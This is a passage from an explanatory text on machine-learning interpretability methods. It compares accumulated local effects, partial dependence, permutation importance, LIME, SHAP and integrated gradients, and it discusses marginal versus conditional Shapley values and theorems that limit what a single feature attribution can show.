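As a formula, with zₖ₋₁ and zₖ as the edges of interval k:

change in interval k = average over cases i in the interval of f(zₖ, other features of i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other features of i)

Subtracting the two predictions for a case separates the features, because both predictions use the same x₂ and anything x₂ adds by itself cancels. In the running model, a small increase in x₁ changes the prediction by 2 + x₂ per unit. The cases near a given x₁ all have x₂ = x₁, so the ALE curve has a slope of 2 + x₁. The table divides the range into four intervals and lists the change each method gives.

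| Method, when x₂ = x₁ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence of x₁ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Accumulated local effects of x₁ | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 16 |
| Average prediction for real cases | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 28 |

Each row correctly measures something different. Partial dependence is the average change in the prediction if someone set x₁ by hand and x₂ could take any value in the data. ALE is the change for cases that already have about that value of x₁, if x₁ moved slightly and x₂ stayed the same. The last row compares real cases with low and high x₁, which also differ in x₂. It is therefore useful for forecasting what the model will predict for the next case with a high x₁, but it doesn't isolate what the model does with x₁ itself.

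For any fixed x₂, the prediction here is a straight line in x₁, but the ALE curve bends upwards because the cases in different intervals have different x₂ values. The curve therefore doesn't show how the prediction changes for one case as its x₁ rises from 0 to 4. Molnar and colleagues mention this as a known criticism of ALE. Apley discusses a similar model, f = x₁x₂ with correlated features, for which partial dependence is flat and ALE is a parabola, and concludes that with a strong interaction and dependent features it is unclear whether the separate effects mean anything. Like partial dependence, ALE also averages over cases, so it can hide interactions. When x₁ and x₂ are independent, both methods give a slope of 4.

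If x₂ equals x₁ in every case, no method can recover the formula from the data alone. The model 3 + 3x₁ + x₁², which ignores x₂, matches the formula's predictions in every real case, and a learner could just as well have produced it. Its partial dependence and ALE slopes for x₁ are both 3 + 2x₁. This is the Rashomon effect again, so the curves describe whichever model the learner found.

### Accurate models with inaccurate curves

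Real features are often strongly correlated, though seldom identical. Apley generated 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise. A network with ten hidden units explained about 97 percent of the variation in held-out data, close to the most that any model could. Apley trained the network 50 times on fresh data. The ALE curves stayed close to the true line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂ every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The networks' high accuracy on the test cases did not rule out these errors, because x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal there too.

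ALE also takes less computation. It runs the model twice per case, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence runs it once per case for every point on the curve. With 50 points, partial dependence needs 25 times as many runs. On census records for 30,162 people, an ALE curve from a model of 6,000 boosted trees took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. The two kinds of curve were nearly identical on those records, so correlated features do not always distort partial dependence. ALE is still in use. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a paper on a rule-based prediction method, uses it with 20 intervals per feature to plot how predicted risk changes.

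Permutation importance has the same weakness as partial dependence. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

To see how much damage this does, Hooker and colleagues generated data from a formula, so that they knew the correct ranking of the features. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features x₁ to x₅ each had a weight of 1, x₆ had a weight of 0, and x₇ to x₁₀ had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 cases, and repeated the experiment 50 times. When the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for all three models. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation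 of 0.9, shuffling ranked those two too high for the forest and the network. It placed them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same weight, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The ranking for the linear regression was still correct.

The difference comes from how the models extrapolate, or predict far from their training data. A linear regression extends its straight line, which matches the true relationship in this experiment. To see what a forest does, Hooker and colleagues generated 200 cases in which the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. The cases lay along a diagonal, from low values of both features to high values of both. Shuffling x₂ scattered them over the whole square, including the corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high.

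A tree has no data in that corner, so it predicts the average outcome of the training cases that share the same endpoint of the tree. Depending on where the tree split, those cases may have low values of both features or high values of both. The forest's prediction in the empty corner therefore changes with x₂, even though the outcome does not, and x₂ looks important. Neural networks' errors follow a less regular pattern. Across 100 networks trained on similar data, the predictions varied more the farther the inputs were from the diagonal.

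Hooker and colleagues tried samples of 100 to 5,000 cases and found that in large samples the exaggeration disappeared when the correlation was weak, but only shrank when it was strong. An analyst who repeatedly discards the lowest-ranked feature could keep two near-duplicates and throw away a more useful feature.

Correlation can make shuffling misleading even without a badly fitted forest. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) considers the model f = x₁ − x₂ when x₂ always equals x₁ and neither is related to the outcome. The model predicts 0 for every real case, so if the features and the outcome all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its average squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks the cancellation and raises the error to 3, which gives x₁ an importance of 2. This correctly reflects the presence of x₁ in the formula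 but is worthless as evidence about the outcome.

### Refitting and conditional shuffling

Hooker and colleagues recommend two changes, preferably together. In conditional shuffling, the analyst replaces each value of a feature with one that is plausible given the case's other features, so a man is never recorded as pregnant. In refitting, the analyst removes or shuffles the feature's column, trains a new model and compares its error with the original's. Because the new model is trained without the feature's information, the analyst doesn't need to run the original model on impossible cases.

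For squared error and an ideal model, all these versions measure the same thing, which is how much accuracy is lost without the information that *only* this feature provides. That can be very different from what ordinary shuffling measures. In the running model with x₂ always equal to x₁, the results are:

| What the analyst does | Rise in average squared error |
|---|---|
| Shuffles x₁ alone | 47.6 |
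| Shuffles x₁ conditionally on x₂ | 0 |
| Removes x₁ and trains a new model | 0 |
| Shuffles x₁ and x₂ together, as pairs | 133.5 |

The zeros arise because x₂ contains all the information in x₁, so a hospital could stop measuring x₁ without losing accuracy. But x₂ also scores zero, and a reader who concluded that both features were irrelevant would discard the only information in the data. Hooker and colleagues therefore advise removing correlated features together as well as one at a time, and Molnar and colleagues suggest shuffling them as a group, which keeps every pair of values realistic.

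Conditional shuffling requires a second model of how each feature depends on the others, and refitting requires a new round of training for each feature. Refitting also produces a different model, so a regulator can't use it to find out how a bank's existing model treats income. Hooker and colleagues say they are interested in the relationship behind the data, not in auditing a fixed model. An auditor can still use ordinary shuffling to see which inputs the model responds to, as long as they remember that some of the responses are to cases that will never arise.

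Refitting after an ordinary shuffle can also produce too many false alarms. Hooker and colleagues added noise features that were correlated with the real ones but provided no extra information about the outcome. A test designed to have a 5 percent false alarm rate often declared these features significant far more frequently, especially when there were many of them. Replacing the values conditionally before refitting brought the rate back to about 5 percent, so they regard this combination as close to a gold standard.

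The choice of method can change which features an analyst keeps. Hooker and colleagues trained a forest on 14 features to predict hourly bike rentals. Temperature ranked as important under ordinary shuffling but as quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling, presumably because the other features contain much of the same information. An analyst who used the ordinary ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that both ordinary and conditional measures have serious shortcomings when features are highly correlated, and proposes building an importance score from ALE instead.

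## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Importance scores and effect curves describe how a model behaves across many cases, but a person who has been refused a loan wants to know about one prediction. Attributions are meant to explain a single prediction by dividing it among its inputs. Three ways of computing them, which appeared in 2016 and 2017, did the most to persuade people that they could explain a black box without replacing it.

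One prediction from the running model, f = 3 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, is enough to compare them. At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, the prediction is 16, which is 3 above the mean of 13.

### Fitting a small model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A model may be far too complicated for a straight line to describe everywhere and still be nearly straight close to one case. For a program that classifies messages, LIME works like this:

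1. List the words in the message. The explanation will use these words, even if the model itself works with something less intelligible.
2. Make thousands of variants of the message by deleting random words, and run the model on each one.
3. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original message and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Pick a handful of words with lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Then fit a linear model to those words, minimising the weighted sum of squared differences between its outputs and the original model's.

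The coefficients of LIME's small model are the explanation. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest with 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly, but in one explanation the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A reader of the explanation could see the problem at once, but the test error could not reveal it because the held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same quirk.

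When the features are numbers, an analyst can vary the values themselves. Very close to x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1, the best linear fit to the example model has a slope of 3 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. If the neighbourhood is so wide that every case in the data counts equally, the slopes are 4 and 3. The neighbourhood's width, σ, therefore determines which feature seems to have the larger effect. In *GeoShapley*, a paper on models of geographical data, Li (2023) calls the lack of guidance on choosing this width one of LIME's biggest challenges.

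Random sampling adds some noise. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it because distant variants get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The small model also cannot represent some behaviour. If a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro", a list of patches cannot explain why, because the colour covers the whole image. If the original model is highly nonlinear even near the case, no linear fit will be faithful. An analyst can check for this by measuring how well the small model matches the original on the variants.

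LIME's slopes of 3 and 5 measure how the prediction would change if x₁ or x₂ changed a little, but not how much each feature contributes to the prediction's 3 points above the mean.

### Sharing out the winnings of a game

Game theory already had a formula for dividing a total exactly. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the players. Li illustrates it with three players. Alone, A earns 5, B earns 10 and C earns 100. A and B together earn 5, A and C earn 120, B and C earn 140, and all three earn 150. The amount a player adds depends on who is already there, so the formula averages that amount over every order in which the players could arrive.

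| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 145 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 30 | 115 |
| B, A, C | −5 | 10 | 145 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 10 | 130 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 7.5 | 20 | 122.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 150. In general, with p players, the value for player j is

φⱼ = sum over all groups S without j of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

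Here v(S) is what group S earns by itself and |S| is the number of players in it. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before j. Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of the following properties:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to what the whole group earns, minus what the empty group earns.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
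- *Dummy*: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if two games are added together, each player's values are added too.

To explain a prediction with Shapley values, an analyst treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), became the standard version of this method, though it was not the first. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one number per feature. They proved that, once an analyst has decided how to represent a missing feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least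 as much as before to every group of features.

A group of players can play without the others, but a model can't run with an input missing. One solution is to let the missing feature vary as it does in the data and average the predictions. For the case x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1, this gives:

| Features revealed | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 13 |
| x₁ = 4 | 21 |
| x₂ = 1 | 10 |
| Both | 16 |

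The 21 is the height of the partial dependence line 5 + 4x₁ at x₁ = 4, and the 10 comes from the corresponding line for x₂. If x₁ comes first, it adds 8, and x₂ then subtracts 5. If x₂ comes first, it subtracts 3, and x₁ then adds 6. Averaging the two orders gives x₁ a share of +7 and x₂ a share of −4, which sum to the 3-point difference between the mean and the prediction.

The share of −4 is negative because x₂ is 1 in this case and 2 on average, and the model predicts less when x₂ is low. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 would raise the prediction from 16 to 21, so an applicant who read the −4 as advice to reduce x₂ would lower their prediction. LIME's narrow fit gives x₂ a slope of +5 at the same point. This is consistent with the share of −4, because the slope measures how the prediction changes with x₂ near this point, while the share measures how much x₂ moves the prediction from the average.

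The same distinction exists in a linear model. Lundberg and Lee note that, if the features are independent, each feature's share is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its mean. Without the product term, the model in our example is 3 + 2x₁ + x₂, and the shares at x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1 would be +4 and −1. An analyst can recover the coefficients, 2 and 1, by plotting the shares of many cases against the feature values, as Li does for this model.

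Now suppose the analyst compares the case with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 instead of with the data. A missing feature is then set to zero. The four predictions become 3, 11, 4 and 16, so x₁ adds 8 or 12 depending on the order, and x₂ adds 1 or 5. The shares are +10 and +3. The model and the case are the same, but the share for x₂ has changed from −4 to +3.

### Adding up slopes from a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, approached the problem through slopes, which software for neural networks can compute quickly. The slope at the case itself can be misleading. Take a model with one feature whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by starting from a baseline, moving to the case in a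 straight line and averaging the slope along the way:

share of xᵢ = (value of xᵢ − baseline value of xᵢ) × average slope of f in the direction of xᵢ along the line

The shares always add up to the difference between the predictions for the case and the baseline. In the running model, the slope is 2 + x₂ for x₁ and 1 + x₁ for x₂, so the averages are easy to check by hand.

| Baseline | Prediction there | Average slope for x₁ | Share of x₁ | Average slope for x₂ | Share of x₂ |
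|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 13 | 3.5 | 2 × 3.5 = +7 | 4 | −1 × 4 = −4 |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 4 × 2.5 = +10 | 3 | 1 × 3 = +3 |

The Shapley formula gave the same two pairs of shares, so the choice between the two methods makes no difference here once the baseline is fixed. Changing the baseline, however, changes the sign of a share. To interpret an attribution, a reader therefore has to ask "compared with what?" Sarpong and Commey (2026) centre their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, on nearly the same question, and they want every study that uses attributions to report the reference it chose. The choice can matter a great deal to the person concerned. Suppose that a bank's model favours high incomes, and that a refused applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than the average successful one. The applicant's income then gets a positive share when the baseline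 is the average applicant and a negative share when it is the average successful applicant, and both are correct.

Sometimes no neutral baseline exists. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for networks that recognise objects. But because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, any black pixel in the photograph gets a share of exactly zero, even if the network identifies the object by its dark parts.

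The two methods agree in the running model because both split the product term evenly, but they can disagree on other functions. Take min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case at (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the case, x₁ is the smaller number, so raising x₂ alone doesn't change the output, and integrated gradients give x₁ all of the output of 1. The Shapley formula gives each feature a half, because raising either one alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

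Proofs of uniqueness have not settled such choices. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy a short list of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples, and it supplies four new sets of axioms that do single the method out. The Shapley formula is also unique, but only after someone has defined the game. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list earlier papers that define the game differently and so get different numbers for the same prediction. They argue that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless as a reason to trust any particular set of numbers. That is a fair criticism of how people cite the theorem, although the theorem still guarantees that the shares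 add up.

### Making Shapley values affordable

Integrated gradients typically need 20 to 300 calls to the network. The method also uses the slope of the model's prediction, so it does not work for random forests and boosted trees, whose predictions stay flat between sudden jumps. Shapley values work for any model, but the exact formula requires the average prediction for every possible group of features. Fifteen features form 32,768 groups, and thirty form more than a billion.

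Lundberg and Lee's general solution, KernelSHAP, turns the problem into a regression much like LIME's. Each row of the regression stands for one group of features, with a 1 for each revealed feature and a 0 for each missing one, and the outcome is the average prediction for that group. LIME's designers chose their weights by judgement, so LIME's coefficients do not generally add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if a group with s of the p features has the weight

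(p − 1) / [(number of groups of size s) × s × (p − s)]

With 15 features, a group of one feature gets 1,716 times as much weight as a group of seven. Very small and very large groups get the most weight because they isolate what a single feature adds. An analyst can therefore run the regression on a sample of the groups and still get a good approximation.

KernelSHAP fills in missing features with values from a background set, which may be all the training data, a random sample or a single typical case. This set serves as the baseline, and using a random sample makes the result partly random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) tested how much this matters for two models of diabetes data with eight features. The models stayed fixed, and each of five runs drew a different background of 100 cases. Between pairs of runs on the same patient, the three leading features were the same 77 percent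 of the time. In the remaining comparisons, rerunning the software could have changed a patient's explanation even though the prediction was identical.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes TreeSHAP, a much faster method for trees. It follows the case down each tree. At a question about a missing feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the fraction of training cases that went that way. In an example from *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024), a case reaches a question about x₂ that leads to a prediction of either 20 or 30. If half the training cases went each way, the prediction without x₂ is 25. Revealing x₂ sends the case to the 20, so x₂ lowers the prediction by 5.

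Doing this separately for every group would take a number of steps proportional to M × 2ᴹ for each endpoint of each tree, where M is the number of features. TreeSHAP keeps track of all the groups at once, which reduces the number of steps to one proportional to D², where D is the depth of the tree. With 20 features and trees of depth 6, TreeSHAP takes roughly 580,000 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. The result is exact for the game that the algorithm defines, so it has none of KernelSHAP's sampling noise. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) made the exact calculation even faster, and Jiang and colleagues extended the calculation from single predictions to each feature's share of a model's overall fit.

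### Removing a feature when features are correlated

Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) point out in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* that when a feature is missing, the fractions TreeSHAP uses at each question ignore what the known features indicate about it. If a tree asks about a person's weight, and the weight is missing but the height is known, a very tall person should be more likely to go down the "heavy" branch, but TreeSHAP gives everyone who reaches that question the same odds.

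Researchers disagree about whether an attribution *should* take such connections into account. There are two ways to define the average prediction for a group S:

- *Marginal* (or interventional): fix the features in S at the case's values, and draw the others from the data regardless of those values.
- *Conditional* (or observational): fix the features in S, and draw the others only as they occur among cases with those values.

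The two are equal when the features are independent, as in the calculations above. When features are correlated, the two generally give different shares. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 4 in the case being explained. The running model predicts 31, and the mean prediction is now 14.3. As the effect curves showed, the model 3 + 3x₁ + x₁², which never uses x₂, makes the same predictions as the running model for every real case.

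| Model | Definition | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | Marginal | +9.3 | +7.3 |
| 3 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | Conditional | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| 3 + 3x₁ + x₁² | Marginal | +16.7 | 0 |
| 3 + 3x₁ + x₁² | Conditional | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The two formulas have different marginal shares but the same conditional shares, because conditional shares depend only on the model's predictions for cases that occur, and both formulas give the same predictions for those cases. Conditional shares split the credit evenly between the two features because either one alone is enough to work out the prediction.

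Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued for marginal values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguished a person's features from the numbers typed into the program. A person's height and weight may be related, but typing in a different height does not change the weight that was entered. To find out how an input affects the output, an analyst should therefore set that input and leave the others as they were, which is the marginal definition. This requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages but then assumed independence to simplify the calculation, so their software in practice computed marginal averages. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal averages were correct despite SHAP's original definition, which they considered wrong, and urged other researchers to stop "improving"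 the software by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection. They fitted a lasso regression to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, and the model used only three of the features. Conditional values still gave non-zero shares to the other seven. A regulator checking that a model does not use a forbidden feature might see such a share and wrongly conclude that it does.

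Supporters of conditional values reply that marginal values require running the model on cases that cannot exist. Hooker and colleagues criticised permutation importance for the same reason. If the model behaves oddly on such cases, its odd behaviour affects the explanation of an ordinary case. Zhou and colleagues report another argument for conditional values, that marginal values can hide a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature. If a lender deletes ethnicity from its data but keeps postcodes, ethnicity gets a marginal share of zero by definition, however closely the lender's decisions follow ethnicity.

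*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) proposes that both sides are right about different tasks. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the point about missing features on health survey records of 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not in the model, so its marginal share was zero, but it received a conditional share because it is correlated with features that were in the model. They suggest using conditional shares to look for hidden bias, but acknowledge that a simple check of correlations can also find stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

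Their example for marginal values is a bank explaining why it refused a loan. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by their shares, and set the features to the average one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a model of this kind a feature's marginal share is exactly the change in the score from setting that feature to its average. The test does confirm that conditional shares can lead an applicant to work on something the bank's model doesn't use.

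An experiment supporting conditional shares used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. The researchers picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, and fitted a lasso regression. When several genes are correlated, lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the one it keeps may not affect the response. Conditional shares spread credit across all the correlated genes, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal shares did. However, genes that don't affect the response also get credit if they are correlated with ones that do. A researcher could use such a ranking to decide which genes to test next, but not to conclude that any one of them affects the response.

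Chen and colleagues got a ranking about as good as the conditional one by changing the model. They fitted an elastic net, a relative of lasso that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and computed ordinary marginal shares. Fitting took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

One rule is to use marginal values to be true to the model and conditional values to be true to the data. This is sound as long as "true to the data" means true to the correlations in the data. Neither definition shows what would happen in the world if someone changed a feature. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal values by default.

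### Estimating the conditional version

Computing conditional values requires estimating how the missing features behave given the known ones. The obvious method is to look up the training cases that match, but this fails when matches are too rare. Sundararajan and Najmi consider data in which every value is unique, as is common with measurements that have several decimal places. Revealing any one feature of a case then leaves that case as the only match, so whichever feature comes first gets the entire difference between the case's prediction and the mean prediction. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same share, regardless of the model. Accepting near matches fixes this, but the shares then depend on how close a match must be.

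*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) sorts the better alternatives into two families. Some generate plausible values for the missing features and average the model's predictions over them. Others train a second model to predict the first model's output from the known features alone, because the best such prediction is the conditional average. In simulations, methods that assumed the right kind of distribution for the data were the most accurate. When the distribution is unknown, as it usually is, Olsen and colleagues recommend either a flexible method of generating values or a second model that resembles the first, such as a forest when the first model is a forest.

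Training a second model for every group of features can take days. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoided most of that work by using TabPFN, a network trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets to make predictions from a new table without further training. They scored each method by how far its averages for the groups were from the model's actual predictions, so lower scores are better.

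On measurements of abalone, a shellfish whose dimensions are strongly correlated, TabPFN scored about 1.14, the best earlier method 1.18, and a method that assumed the measurements were independent 9.14. TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the best earlier method about 12 hours, although they ran on different hardware. On census data with 14 features and 16,384 groups, TabPFN took three days, compared with 35 for methods that use trees. It was slightly less accurate than those methods, probably because the model being explained was itself made of trees.

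Conditional estimates also vary from run to run. In the diabetes experiment from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, pairs of conditional runs agreed on the three leading features 83.9 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for marginal runs. Margins of error would show readers which differences to ignore. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two current packages for conditional values, shapr and xplainfi, do not supply margins proven to contain the true value at a stated rate, and it develops a theory for computing them. That theory covers a feature's importance across a whole population, so it would not provide margins for a single applicant's shares.

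## Whether attributions describe the model they explain

Shapley values and integrated gradients divide a prediction into shares that add up exactly, but those shares may still reveal little about what the model does. Sarpong and Commey list several tests of faithfulness that are not equivalent. One checks only that the shares add up to the right total, so both methods pass it automatically. Another removes the features with the largest shares and measures how far the prediction falls. This checks whether an attribution predicts how the model responds when its inputs change, which is what most users want to know.

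### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for flexible models a single attribution may give no reliable answer to that question. Their theorems apply to any method with two properties, which Shapley values and integrated gradients both have:

- *Completeness*: the shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline, which is Shapley's efficiency property under another name.
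- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The problem arises even in a model f with a single feature x. If the baseline is x = 0 and the case being explained is x = 1, completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal f(1) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
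|---|---|---|---|---|
| The straight line f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Climbs to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls | 0 | 1 | +1 | −2 |
| Falls from 3 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then follows the straight line | 3 | 1 | −2 | +1 |

The straight line and the peaked function have the same attribution, but a small increase in x raises one prediction and lowers the other. The bottom function behaves exactly like the straight line near the case, yet its attribution has the opposite sign. Each attribution correctly measures the difference between the predictions at the baseline and the case, but contains no information about how the prediction changes between them.

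The same construction works with many features. For models that use only feature j, linearity reduces the problem to that one feature. Changing the function far from the case can then give the feature any share, without changing how the model behaves near the case.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a hypothesis test. A user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the prediction responds when xⱼ moves a limited distance from its present value, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The user sees only the attribution for this case. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that fit the first description, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability among all models that fit the second. The main theorem is that

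specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who sees an attribution of +1 and answers "it rises" with probability q is right with probability q for the straight line and 1 − q for the peaked function. A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin is right with probability 0.5 for each. Both pairs add up to 1, so no choice of q does better than the coin on both functions, which is what "no better than random guessing" means here. The theorem is about the worst case over models, and it does not imply that attributions mislead people half the time on the models they use.

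The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary on both sides of the case, and at least one training example in the baseline must lie outside the range the user is interested in. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that show either behaviour near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Common neural networks can represent such functions exactly, although training is not guaranteed to produce them.

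### From worst cases to trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues considered curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, to see how often the sign of an attribution is misleading. For n = 2, a case at x = 1, and a baseline with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope at the case is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 percent of the time.

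They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, including credit applications and measurements of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the predictions. They then checked whether a user could have learned from the attributions which way to move the feature to get a higher prediction, and whether the prediction was unusually sensitive to that feature.

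SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the network's plain gradient did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image results are weaker evidence against the methods because each test concerned a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does.

The poor results on tables are unsurprising, because both of the user's questions are about small changes, while a share compares the case with a baseline that may be far away. The share of −4 for x₂ in the running model was correct, but a reader could wrongly infer from it that raising x₂ would lower the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues found this kind of inference in a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on survival. If a function rises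 from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 0.5, then returns to 0 at the case, x = 1, the attribution is zero even though the prediction is falling steeply at the case.

Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then query the model repeatedly. To find out whether a higher income would help a refused applicant, an analyst can enter higher incomes and compare the predictions, which amounts to drawing one line of an ICE plot. If the analyst knows a limit on how steeply the prediction can change, they can also calculate how many queries are enough. For example, if the prediction never changes by more than the feature does, the probability of detecting an effect of 0.01 from changes of up to 0.05 is 1 − 0.6ⁿ with n random queries. Five queries therefore give a 92 percent chance, with no false alarms. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, a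 chance of over 90 percent requires about 20,000 queries. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so this remedy suits narrow questions.

### What the theorems leave open

If a user knows that a model is linear, they can work out its coefficients from the shares in a single attribution. The model's slope reliably shows the effect of infinitesimally small changes, but SHAP and integrated gradients do not. Restricting the class of models can also help. If the prediction can only rise or only fall as income increases, whatever the values of the other features, the peaked function is ruled out. The sign of income's share then shows the direction, provided the user knows whether the applicant's income is above or below the baseline.

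The theorems also apply only to a user who has the attribution for a single case. In the example with one feature, an analyst who plotted the attributions of many cases against x would recover the whole curve, shifted up or down by a constant. The plots for the three functions in the table would look clearly different. Many attributions together can therefore be much more informative than one, which helps a researcher studying a model but not an applicant who receives a single list of reasons.

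*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends these methods against what it calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until someone has perfectly defined what it measures. The essay accepts many of the criticisms, but mostly as guidance for research. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, is less hopeful, arguing that researchers can guarantee good explanations only in simple settings where people hardly need them. The linear case supports this argument, since anyone who can see a linear model can read its coefficients directly.

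### When methods disagree about one prediction

Practitioners often run several methods on the same prediction and get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attributions. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the raw numbers were not comparable between methods. They considered methods to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

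Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words in the same position.

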